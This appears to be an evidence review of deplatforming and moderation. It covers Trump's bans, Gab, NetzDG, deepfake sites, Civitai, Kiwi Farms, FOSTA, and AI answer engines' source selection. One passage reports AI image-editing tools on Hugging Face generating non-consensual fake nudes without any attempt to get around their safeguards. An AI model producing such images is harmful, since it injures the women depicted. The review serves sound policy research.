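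Twitter use did not change immediately, then declined very slightly. Visits to 28 alternative sites, which ranged from Gab and BitChute to news sites such as Breitbart, jumped by 6% and then tapered off. How long the increase lasted depends on the baseline: it was gone after about eight days compared with the rising trend of early January, but would have taken more than five weeks to disappear compared with the level just before the ban. The early January trend is based on only five days, beginning on New Year's Day, so neither estimate is very reliable.

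The attack, rather than the ban, could have caused the jump. Wei and Yang checked this by repeating the analysis around YouTube's suspension of Trump, five days after Twitter's. Users of both sites had heard about the attack, but Trump had 88 million followers on Twitter and only 2.8 million on YouTube. Most of the effects did not appear in the YouTube analysis, which suggests that the Twitter ban caused the jump.

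The people who tried alternative social networks were mostly readers of right-wing news. Daily use of these networks rose by 8.9 percentage points among people who had viewed at least one page from a strongly right-leaning outlet in early January, and by 12.3 points among those who had viewed ten or more. For readers of left-leaning news, no alternative network was among the 30 sites that gained most, and frequent readers of such news used Twitter more after the ban.

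Right-wing readers also made fewer visits to alternative news sites, such as The Epoch Times and The Gateway Pundit. Among the most frequent readers, use of these sites fell by 12.3 points, the same amount by which use of alternative social networks rose. Some of the apparent migration from Twitter may therefore have been people switching from one kind of fringe site to another, which would make the net increase in exposure to fringe material smaller.

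Most people who began using alternative sites did not cut back on Twitter, so "migration" is a misleading word for what they did. Like the Reddit users who also joined fringe sites, they could add to spillover by bringing material back to Twitter.

### A larger and more hateful Gab

Gab, a network that advertises its lack of censorship, grew quickly. Buntain and colleagues collected 17.5 million of its public posts and found that the daily number rose from about 58,000 in the month before the attack to 129,000 in the month after it. By April it had dropped to 74,000, still above the level before the attack. Google searches for Gab also spiked in January and were much lower by spring.

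The average post also became more hateful and stayed so for months. Because the researchers tracked the site as a whole, they could not tell whether existing members had changed or more hateful people had joined. When they tested their software on posts that people had labeled, fewer than half of those it flagged as hateful really were. But its error rate was stable over time in the test data, and Google's Perspective tool showed a similar rise.

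Hate speech on Twitter rose by more than half in the week of the attack, although some of those tweets were probably condemning the rioters or quoting them. Over the next two months the overall level was not clearly different from December's, but anti-Black hate speech remained about 15% higher. False links and hate speech moved in different directions on Twitter, so a study of only one would give an incomplete account of the bans.

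Twitter was also much larger than Gab. It carried about 390 million tweets a day, some 3,000 times the number of posts the researchers collected from Gab at its busiest. An increase or decrease on Twitter too small for them to detect could outweigh any change on Gab.

Buntain and colleagues do not claim that the bans caused any of these changes. Their strongest evidence that people moved deliberately is that Facebook users told their followers where to find them on Rumble, a video site, while complaining about censorship. Political posts mentioning Rumble peaked at more than 1,100 a day on 13 January and fell to about 200 a day by the end of April.

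### What happened to the audiences of banned influencers

The January bans are an extreme case, and a larger sample gives a better idea of what usually happens. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024), in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, studied 165 bans of 101 politicians, commentators and other influencers. They found the bans by searching Reddit for news and checked each one by hand. They measured public attention by Google searches for each person and views of the person's Wikipedia page. Neither measure comes from the platform that imposed the ban, so both could still include people who kept following an influencer elsewhere.

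Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the banned person were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been (plausible range 46% to 75%), and Wikipedia views were 43% lower (24% to 57%). Attention seems to have fallen further for people banned over misinformation than for people banned for other reasons. Attention to Trump also fell, but Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming reduces overall attention to online figures* points out that the 6 January attack makes his case hard to interpret.

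The comparison group consisted of influencers whom platforms banned later. They are a better comparison than ordinary celebrities because, like the influencers already banned, they eventually broke the rules badly enough to lose an account. But platforms often ban someone at the height of a scandal, when attention would soon drop anyway, and people in the comparison group may have been attracting more attention as their own scandals approached. Both patterns would make bans look more effective than they are. The falls were large and lasted a year, so bans probably explain a good part of them, but the true effect could be smaller than estimated.

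Searches and page views are also a poor measure of how active an influencer's most committed followers are. People tend to look up a name when they have just come across it in a feed or an argument. Devoted followers who already have the influencer's Telegram channel don't need to search, so a ban could greatly reduce searches while they remain as active as ever.

Suppose, for example, that an influencer has 100,000 viewers, of whom 5,000 are devoted and the rest watch because the platform shows them the videos. After a ban, all 5,000 devoted viewers follow the influencer to a new site, but only one in ten of the others does. The audience shrinks by about 85%, to 14,500. The devoted share rises from a twentieth to about a third only because most of the other viewers left, even though nobody became more devoted.

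The ban removed most of the harm if the main harm was that casual viewers came to believe the influencer's claims, but very little if it came from devoted followers who threatened people, unless those followers had needed a large platform to find their targets.

A British case is broadly similar. Facebook removed Britain First, a far-right group with 1.8 million followers there, in 2018. The group attracted about 12,000 followers on Gab, less than 1% of its Facebook total, according to earlier research that Buntain and colleagues cite. Many of the Facebook followers had probably clicked a button once and rarely seen a post since, so the loss of active supporters was surely smaller.

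Studies of individual users appear to conflict. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter's earlier bans of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones and two other influencers, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin. Conversation about all three declined, and their supporters became less active and less toxic on Twitter. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, cite studies that matched banned Twitter users with accounts of the same name on Gab and found that these users became more active and more toxic there.

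These findings are compatible because they concern different people. Supporters who stayed on Twitter had lost the person who stirred them up. The Gab comparison includes only banned users who cared enough to open a new account there under their old name, not those who gave up.

### Did anything change offline?

Müller and Schwarz report in *The effects of online content moderation* that after Twitter deleted Trump's account, the toxicity of tweets by his followers fell by about 25% relative to a representative sample of American users, and the total number of tweets also fell. People who followed one of Trump's followers, but not Trump, were affected too. The change was larger among Republicans and in tweets that supported Trump. These are all changes on Twitter, and none shows that the ban prevented violence.

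There is some reason to think that Twitter's removal of Trump's account could have helped prevent another attack. Müller, Schwarz and Shen's *Social Media vs. Democracy* found that exposure to Twitter predicted participation in the Capitol attack and belief that the election was fraudulent. The study used differences in Twitter use that were plausibly unrelated to people's existing politics, so Twitter may have helped cause both. But a platform that contributed to one attack might not have contributed to another, and removing one account is very different from never having had Twitter. The arrests after the riot would also have deterred many people, even without the ban.

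Germany offers better evidence about violence. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove hateful posts promptly or face fines of up to €50 million. The fines took effect in January 2018, after a wave of attacks on refugees. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compares German municipalities according to how many residents followed the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against refugees.

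If online hate had been contributing to the attacks, the law should have reduced them most where the most people had been seeing it. Anti-refugee incidents fell by an additional 1% for each standard deviation more AfD followers per head. This effect is small, and it is a difference between municipalities, not the fall in Germany as a whole.

To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a synthetic control for Germany from 21 other countries, which implied about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year. This figure depends on countries recording hate crimes consistently over time, which is a strong assumption. The municipal comparison avoids that problem, but attacks had already been declining since 2016 and might have declined fastest where they had been most common. The researchers found that municipalities with many and few AfD followers had followed similar trends before the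 law, which makes this less likely.

Hate crime counts include attacks no matter where the attackers met. If people who lost their posts on Facebook had organized just as well on Telegram, attacks should not have fallen. Even a small reduction is therefore evidence about net harm, which counts of posts or visits cannot provide.

The law seems to have worked by making it harder for attackers to find each other. Jiménez Durán and colleagues read descriptions of 10,080 incidents and noted how many people had taken part in each. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals. Attitudes to refugees did not improve among social media users, or among AfD supporters in particular. So a measure can reduce violence without making people less hostile, provided that it makes it harder for them to find each other.

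Refugee-related tweets also became less toxic after the law took effect, by 19% among the users who had been most toxic. Part of this drop occurred because the researchers could collect only tweets that Twitter had not deleted. Civil society groups interviewed for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* thought the law had made little difference to how much hate speech people saw. They may have been right about the people they helped, since average toxicity can fall while many victims still see as much abuse as before.

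Germany's NetzDG law targeted posts on all large networks at once, whereas Amazon's decision removed one small network and left its rivals open. This may be why the law reduced harm overall and the Parler shutdown apparently did not. But the two studies measured very different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When banned accounts returned

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, reinstated Trump's account on 19 November and let many other banned users return. If the bans had been reducing harmful posts on the site, lifting them should have increased those posts.

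*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found a large increase in hate speech after Musk bought Twitter, with no sign of a return to earlier levels. But Musk also cut the company's workforce sharply and, according to Northeastern University, dissolved its trust and safety team. The researchers did not separate returning accounts from the rest, so they could not show how much of the increase came from previously banned users. Trump can hardly have contributed directly, because he posted almost nothing on the site until August 2024.

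The return of banned users may also have driven others away. PsyPost's *Elon Musk's Twitter takeover triggered academic exodus, study suggests* reports that academics' use of Twitter had been declining since 2021 and then dropped sharply around 19 November 2022. Trump was reinstated on that date, but Musk was making many other changes at the time that could also have led academics to leave. Under NetzDG, by contrast, the number of people using the regulated platforms in Germany rose by about 8%. A platform that counts only the users it loses through bans may therefore overlook people who stay away because of abuse.

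Evidence from temporary bans suggests that influencers do not automatically regain their audience when they return. In the study of 101 influencers, temporary bans reduced attention about as much as permanent ones, perhaps because casual viewers found someone else to watch and never noticed that the ban had ended. But those bans all took place by August 2021, when the platforms' rules were stricter. Musk also restored many people's old Twitter accounts with their followers, whereas creators readmitted to YouTube have to start new channels. People who returned to Twitter, which Musk renamed X, probably regained their audience more easily.

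A direct test would compare the followers of reinstated accounts with the followers of accounts that stayed banned, to see whether the first group began sharing more links to false information or more abuse. McCabe and colleagues' panel would have suited this test, but X has ended the free data access that made such research possible. According to Northeastern University, access in 2024 cost up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.

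## Closing a dedicated site: deepfake pornography and harassment forums

Parler's users moved to existing networks, but after one of Reddit's bans someone built a replacement. In February 2018 Reddit closed r/deepfakes, where people used AI to put real women's faces into pornographic videos. The forum had more than 90,000 users (Farokhmanesh, 2018, *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web*). A dedicated site called MrDeepfakes opened eight days after the ban (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023, *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*). It became the best-known site of its kind, and its members also bought and sold custom videos.

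MrDeepfakes closed after seven years. On 5 May 2025 its homepage carried a notice saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn, that data had been lost and that the site would not return, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It became law on 19 May. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not establish why the provider had left, though the timing suggests a connection to the Act.

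After the 2018 ban, the suppressed activity clearly reappeared elsewhere, in a more durable form. How much the ban changed the total amount of activity is unclear, because the technology was new and spreading, and somebody would probably have opened a dedicated site eventually even without the ban. The 2025 closure gave researchers a chance to measure what happened next.

### Three sites that stayed open

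In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted weekly posts on the anonymous message board 4chan and two other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

For each section where people shared or requested deepfakes, the researchers built a synthetic control from the same site's sections for other kinds of pornography, matched to activity before the House vote. To check whether a later gap from the control could be due to chance, they ran *placebo tests*, repeating the analysis as if each of the other sections had been the one affected. They then ranked all the sections by how much worse the control fitted after the vote than before. A section would rank first of 27 by chance about 4% of the time.

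| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap from control | Placebo rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
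| 4chan, requests board | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The increase on Website A is very large, because its deepfake section averaged only about 1,500 posts a week over the whole period. The 4chan increase is about a third of that board's average. It is also less certain. With only ten boards to compare, even first place leaves a 10% probability of a chance result, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard. An outage had also taken 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so its boards were still recovering when the House voted. ("Newly active" means that a contributor had not posted for two months, so some of the 111 on Website A were old members coming back.)

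The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" categories on Website B did not change significantly, which is hard to explain by migration alone. MrDeepfakes specialized in celebrities, so its displaced users might be expected to post in those categories. They may have used the "AI-generated" label instead, or existing users may have switched labels. Website B had introduced that label only recently, so some of its growth could come from people getting used to it. The label also doesn't show whether the person in the picture is real.

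### Whether the closure caused the increase

Posts on Website A began to rise above the control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote and seven before MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. This is possible because Website A appears to ignore removal requests, which would make it a sensible place to move. When the researchers moved the start of the analysis back to 16 March, they found a similar gap of 763 posts a week, which confirms that posting rose but doesn't show why.

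Better tools could have produced the same pattern. A new image or video generator makes deepfakes easier to produce but not other genres of pornography, so a control built from those genres cannot remove its effect. Such tools do matter on these sites. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, examined 4chan's requests board for 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos. About a third were videos, and Wan, a family of freely available video models, generated two thirds of those.

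Another weakness of the control is that the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers real intimate images as well as fake ones. The comparison sections include voyeur and homemade pornography, some of which people probably post without consent. If the law discouraged those posts, the control would be too low and the increase in deepfakes would look larger than it was.

The study also cannot separate the effects of the law from those of the closure, which may have worked in opposite directions. Fear of prosecution could have deterred some people while the loss of MrDeepfakes sent others to Website A. The study did not test the whole law either, because its data end in September 2025 and platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal procedures. The researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking images down, but the Act did not yet require them to.

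Many people on 4chan also wanted something that MrDeepfakes did not officially offer. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts on the requests board and found that 86% asked for sexual fakes, mostly of people who seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. MrDeepfakes restricted its content to celebrities, although some private people appeared there anyway. Website A, which requires targets to have some public profile, was a much closer substitute, but it is also the site where the rise came too early.

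The study does not subtract the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so it cannot give a net figure, but a rough estimate is possible. Earlier researchers had counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes over seven years, or about 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. Even if MrDeepfakes had been three times as busy as usual in its last months, the gain on Website A would exceed the loss, so total posting probably rose. The figures also suggest that most of the extra posts were not displaced from MrDeepfakes, because it had never produced that many.

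There is good evidence that deepfake posting did not fall after MrDeepfakes closed, but only weak evidence that the closure made it rise, since posting might have risen even more if the site had stayed open. Counts of posts also leave out the audience. When the site closed, its whole library of videos went offline, and nobody has measured how many of its viewers found another library.

### Google's demotion of deepfake sites

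A year before MrDeepfakes closed, Google tried to make it harder to find. In mid-2023, Google Search supplied 44% of the site's 4 million desktop visits, according to The Star's *Google works to reduce non-consensual deepfake porn in search* (2024). Google began ranking such sites lower in spring 2024. On 31 July it announced that it would demote any site from which it had removed many fake explicit images, much as it had done with pirate sites.

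In Google's announcement, *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, Higham (2024) wrote that the year's changes had reduced exposure to explicit images by more than 70% on searches for fakes of a named person. The figure does not measure visits to deepfake sites, and Google gave no number for the effect of demoting those sites.

The closest thing to an independent test is data from Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic. Its estimates show that American visits from search engines to the two largest deepfake sites fell sharply between April and May 2024. The data include other search engines, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) notes that Google accounts for at least 80% of searches, so demotion probably did reduce the number of people arriving through Google. The data cannot show whether regular visitors typed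 the address instead.

MrDeepfakes was not hidden very well, however. Indicator reported that it still got 60% of its traffic from unpaid search results in June 2024. That figure covers all search engines, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 44%, which covers only Google on desktops. The share from search can also rise while search visits fall, if other visits fall faster. Still, a site that most visitors reach through a search engine could lose much of its remaining traffic if it were delisted, and campaigners criticized Google for demoting these sites instead of delisting them. Higham replied that blunt measures could also hide adult performers' consensual work.

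Google tries to show news articles about deepfakes instead. These may satisfy someone who has heard about a scandal, but not someone who wants the pictures. By contrast, many people looking for a pirated film accepted a legal copy as a substitute. Indicator also pointed out that the penalty had little effect on "undresser" sites, which make a fake nude from an uploaded photograph. These sites usually don't host the images they make, so Google has few images to remove and little reason to demote them.

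### Where Civitai's models went

Some companies have tried to restrict the tools for making deepfakes. Civitai is a site where people share AI models, including *LoRAs*, small files that adapt an image generator to a particular subject. Someone can make a LoRA of a real person from as few as 20 photographs, and anyone who downloads it can then generate unlimited pictures of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 models of real people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times. Of the roughly 2,000 examined closely, 96% depicted women.

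Civitai first tried reducing visibility. In spring 2025 it stopped people from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May it banned AI models made to depict real people altogether, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, and deleted at least 50,000 of them.

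Users had expected this and organized on the chat service Discord to save the models. By July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported. They gave the files names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A separate website let people look up a deleted model and get a link to the copy.

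About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared, and the true share was probably higher, since 404 Media could count only the copies it found. The archivists would also have had good reason to save the popular models first. If a tenth of the models accounted for most of the downloads, the ban would have reduced use far less than the number of deletions suggests. But newcomers now had to know about the lookup site, which makes little difference to committed seekers but may well stop casual ones.

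There are signs that some of the sharing moved to 4chan. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) reports a spike in shared tools and files there after the ban and calls it possible displacement. But its data begin on 9 June 2025, so the spike can't be compared with an earlier level. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the models 4chan users shared through one archive had been deleted at their original source but could still be downloaded. This shows that copies can survive deletion, but not how many people use them.

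The ban may also matter less as the tools improve. The campaign group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would make fake nudes even when testers did not try to get around safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Someone with such a tool and a photograph of the victim does not need a special model of them. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes after Civitai's ban, so we don't know whether it worked.

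### Kiwi Farms and an owner who would not give up

MrDeepfakes closed after losing its data and a service provider. When others tried to force Kiwi Farms offline, a forum whose members single out people to harass, its owner still had his data and found new providers. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) follows that attempt.

In August 2022 a forum member falsely told police that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She then campaigned for technology companies to drop the forum. On 3 September Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, withdrew its service. Other companies followed, including several of the 15 or so that form the backbone of the internet. The forum went completely offline for about a week in September and again in October. Each time, the owner rebuilt it, eventually using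 his own hosting company.

While Kiwi Farms was down, members talked in its Telegram channels. On some days in October and November, the forum and Telegram together carried more messages than the forum alone had before. Most members went back once the forum reopened, and its main rival gained no noticeable activity. By the end of 2022, Kiwi Farms had about half as many daily posts and users as before the campaign. Those who stayed posted nearly as often as before, so most of the fall came from people leaving.

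Vu and colleagues report that about 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. These percentages are misleading as evidence that casual users give up and committed ones don't. The researchers defined the core as the 5,159 accounts that had written 80% of all earlier posts and treated the other 52,430 as casual. Together with the 1,571 accounts that first posted after the disruption, these make up every account that had posted since 2013. Someone who wrote one message in 2015 and never came back therefore counts as having left because of the campaign. Some core members must also have quit years earlier. A fair comparison would include only people active in, say, the three months before the campaign.

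The publicity also brought in new people. Searches for Kiwi Farms briefly rose sevenfold, and about 1,500 newcomers posted after the disruption. For their first two weeks, their posts scored more than twice as high for toxicity as before. The scores then gradually fell to the level of older members' posts.

If the number of posts is a fair measure of harm, about half the harm remained in late 2022, not counting Telegram. After the study period, the forum at one point returned to its old level of activity, before further disruption pushed it mainly onto the dark web in mid-2023. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment itself. A few dozen dedicated members can ruin someone's life, so halving the number of posts may have done little for the people they targeted.

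The researchers conclude that closing a site is unlikely to work unless its operators are arrested or otherwise deterred. The contrast with MrDeepfakes partly supports this conclusion, because that site stayed closed once its operators stopped trying to keep it online. But people still posted deepfakes elsewhere.

### The sex-advertising sites closed in 2018

In the spring of 2018, the two largest American sites for commercial sex ads stopped running them. Craigslist removed its personal ads on 23 March, after Congress passed FOSTA, a law that made platforms liable for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. The Department of Justice seized Backpage on 6 April. Supporters of the law hoped it would reduce trafficking, while opponents feared that sex workers would lose a way to screen clients and face more violence on the street.

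*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared 153 cities by how heavily people there had used Craigslist and Backpage. By the seventh month, each ad lost from either site had led to 0.73 new ads on other sites. The average over the whole period was lower, about 0.4, because the market took time to move. More than three quarters of the new ads were on foreign sites, which American law could not easily reach.

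This is better evidence of displacement than the deepfake study provides. Zeng and colleagues could measure what the closed sites had carried, and advertising on other sites increased most in the cities that had lost the most. A general growth in online advertising would not match that pattern as closely. The other sites were also close substitutes, with similar layouts and sections for each city, and most appeared in the first 20 Google results for phrases such as "escort sites".

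The researchers also looked at offline harm and found no significant effect on reported trafficking, prostitution arrests, rapes or killings of women. Only some of these results are precise, though the researchers describe them all that way. Their standard errors imply that trafficking reports could have fallen by a third or risen by more than a quarter. For killings of women, the range is from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 20%. An earlier study found that the arrival of Craigslist's sex ads reduced such killings by 10% to 17%, so the data cannot rule out a reversal of that size. The estimate for rapes is much tighter, from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 8%.

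There may also have been some benefit, since fewer than one new ad appeared for each ad lost. In an early draft of *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues found that prices for the youngest age group rose by 7% to 17% relative to those for older groups. They take this as a sign that it had become harder to sell minors. Some of the remaining sites had also adopted rules against underage ads, so the average ad may have become less harmful even though most of the market survived. However, prices are indirect evidence, and reviewers on the sites had guessed the ages.

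### When an image harms someone without an audience

A sexual deepfake can harm a woman as soon as she learns that it exists, even if nobody else sees it, whereas an unseen copy of a pirated film or false news story does almost no harm. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) cites Law Commission findings that victims often describe feeling sexually objectified and losing control over how their bodies are portrayed. Sabrina Javellana, one of the youngest elected officials in Florida's history, found fake nudes of herself on 4chan in 2021. The abuse drove her out of public life, according to Indicator, which cites The New York Times.

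When a man asks 4chan users to make a fake nude from a photograph of his coworker, he is the person she would least want to see it. Ranking the thread lower in search results does not help her, because he will see the image anyway. Blackmailers need only one copy, and a picture posted with the victim's name and address can lead a stalker to her home after only a few views.

Whether closing a site seems to reduce harm can depend on what is counted. Suppose a site hosts one deepfake each of 100 women, and each deepfake gets 10,000 views. After the site closes, people post one deepfake each of 120 other women on obscure forums, where each gets 100 views. Total views fall by almost 99%, from 1 million to 12,000, but the number of new victims rises by 20%.

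The number of people who see a deepfake still matters to many victims. A video that ranks high in a search for a woman's name can reach her family and future employers. MrDeepfakes kept its videos available for years, while 4chan threads usually disappear within days. For a celebrity whose fakes were on MrDeepfakes, the site's closure may have helped even if the total number of deepfakes grew.

The victims may be changing too. Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the AI-made sexual material on 4chan's requests board depicted non-celebrities, compared with less than 5% in earlier studies. Part of that difference arises because researchers looked at different sites, as MrDeepfakes excluded private individuals and 4chan does not. But if some former viewers of celebrity fakes have begun to request fakes of women they know, *k* for those viewers is well above 1, even if few others see the pictures.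 No study has followed individual users closely enough to show whether this has happened.

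## When an AI assistant gives one answer instead of a list of results

After Google demoted MrDeepfakes in 2024, people could still find it by scrolling further through the results. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT usually writes a *synthesized answer*, one text made from several sources, instead of listing results. Google Search now often places such an answer, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary results. Liu (2026) reports in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* that these summaries appeared on about 40% of American searches by mid-2026. A synthesized answer has no lower-ranked results to move a harmful site into, so a company that wants to make the site harder to find has to act while the software is choosing its sources.

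### How an assistant chooses its sources

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether apricot kernels cure cancer. (They don't, and eating them can cause cyanide poisoning.) A shop that sells the kernels as a cure has a page on this subject. Most assistants go through roughly the following steps to answer, and a company could reduce the shop's visibility at any of them.

1. The model decides whether to search at all. It may answer from what it learned in training, so a developer can limit the shop's influence by leaving its pages out of the training data.
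2. The model rewrites the question as one or more search queries. "Apricot kernels cancer cure" will probably bring up sellers, while "apricot kernels clinical evidence" will bring up hospitals.
3. A search engine retrieves pages that match the queries. If the engine has delisted the shop, its page cannot appear. If it has only demoted the shop, the page may or may not make the cutoff.
4. Software re-ranks the retrieved pages by how well they fit the question, and can apply another penalty here.
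5. The software selects passages from the best pages and gives them to the model. A page that supplies no passage has no influence on this answer.
6. The model writes the text. It can repeat the shop's claim, rebut it or ignore it.
7. The product shows links to its sources. If it drops the link to the shop but keeps the claim, it hides the source without reducing the harm.

How much the search steps matter depends on the product. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI systems. A version of GPT-4o that could choose whether to search consulted less than one web page per question on average, while Perplexity's Sonar retrieved 14. If GPT-4o had already learned the claim in training, delisting the shop would do little to change its answers.

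### Why position matters less than inclusion

A page loses some of its readers with each step down a ranked list, whereas an AI assistant's answer either draws on a source or leaves it out. Suppose 1,000 people ask about apricot kernels. The table uses invented numbers to show how many would see the shop's claim at different positions in the search ranking.

| Shop's rank | People who open its page from a list | Readers of an answer based on the top 5 results | Readers of an answer based on the closest matches among 50 results |
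|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

In a list, the shop loses more than half its readers when it drops from third place to sixth. If an assistant uses only the top five results, moving the shop from third to fifth changes nothing, but moving it to sixth removes it completely. If the assistant checks 50 results and picks the closest matches, even a demotion to fortieth place has no effect, because the shop's page fits the question so well, and the claim reaches 1,000 people instead of one.

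The example is exaggerated in two ways. Reading one sentence in an answer is not the same as visiting a shop, and the assistant may mention the claim only to rebut it. Answers also vary. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches about two months later, only 18% of the pages used by AI Overviews appeared in both rounds, compared with 45% for ordinary results. If the shop contributes to one answer in five, about 200 of the 1,000 people will see its claim. A company can still change how many people see the claim, even though each answer either includes it or doesn't.

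The last column also shows what happens when searching takes no effort. Demotion relies on people giving up, as most of the would-be pirates in the film experiment did, but an assistant can run many extra searches in seconds. This could raise *m*, the share of committed seekers who still reach the material. Casual viewers could be affected more, because an assistant may show them, without being asked, the contents of a fortieth result they would never have looked at.

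### Whether old rankings carry over

How often this happens depends on whether assistants use the same rankings as the list. Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,706 queries to each system in 2025. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews drew on were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with 11,500 queries in December 2025. AI Overviews and Google's first page each had about nine sources, and roughly three were the same. The average overlap, measured as the number of sources in both lists divided by the number in either list, was 0.18. *User First Intelligence* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found a smaller gap in an audit of 55,393 queries, with nearly 30% of cited domains missing from the first page. The studies used different queries,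 which may explain some of the disagreement.

A high rank does not guarantee a place in the answer either. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of Google's top five results on medical questions. Liu found almost the same rate, 44%, for sites in the top ten across a much wider range of searches.

Chatbots from other companies differ from Google's list even more. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that GPT-4o cited no domain from Google's top ten for more than half of the study's queries. Chatbots may also cite fewer sources. OpenAI's Search GPT cited a median of three, according to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), while Google's first page listed nine or ten.

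These figures show that assistants often use pages that few people would have reached through a list. But none of these studies looked separately at sites that Google had demoted, so they do not show that assistants undo demotions. A page outside the top 100 for the user's question might rank first for one of the rewritten queries, in which case the system would still be following the ranking.

Delisting should carry over to AI answers more reliably than demotion does, at least within one company. Google uses the same index for its search results and its AI overviews, so a page missing from the index cannot appear in either. But a site one company removes may still appear in another company's answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that AI search products differ considerably in which sites they tend to cite, and that Chinese products rarely cite the English-language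 sites it examined.

Researchers could test whether Google's demotion of pirate sites carries over to AI assistants by comparing how often assistants cite the demoted sites with how often they cite similar sites that Google has not demoted.

It is also unclear whether assistants use better sources than those in a list of results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the domains cited in overviews were more credible than the first-page results beside them. However, its credibility ratings seem to have covered only about 60% of the cited sources, and obscure sites are the least likely to be rated. Grossman and colleagues found that AI search relied on less credible sources for sensitive subjects such as politics. On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* found that ordinary results included more academic and government health sites, while overviews cited more commercial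 publishers. A harmful page may therefore be more likely to be used on the subjects where it could do the most damage.

### Few people click through to the sources

How much harm a bad source in an answer does depends partly on how many people visit it. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was an overview, in 26% of visits compared with 16%.

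Google tends to show overviews for certain kinds of question, and people may click on fewer results for those questions anyway. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query and for individual habits. But the researchers collected the results pages in April, weeks after many of the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

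*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports stronger evidence from a randomized trial. For two weeks, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the overview was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a fall of 38%. A later summary in ProMarket puts the fall at 39.8%. People who lost the overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. The trial covered only Chrome on desktop computers, so phone users may behave differently.

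ChatGPT appears to send people to other sites even less often. Liu cites research by Shi and colleagues in which 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. But many ChatGPT sessions aren't about finding a website, so the gap partly reflects what people use it for.

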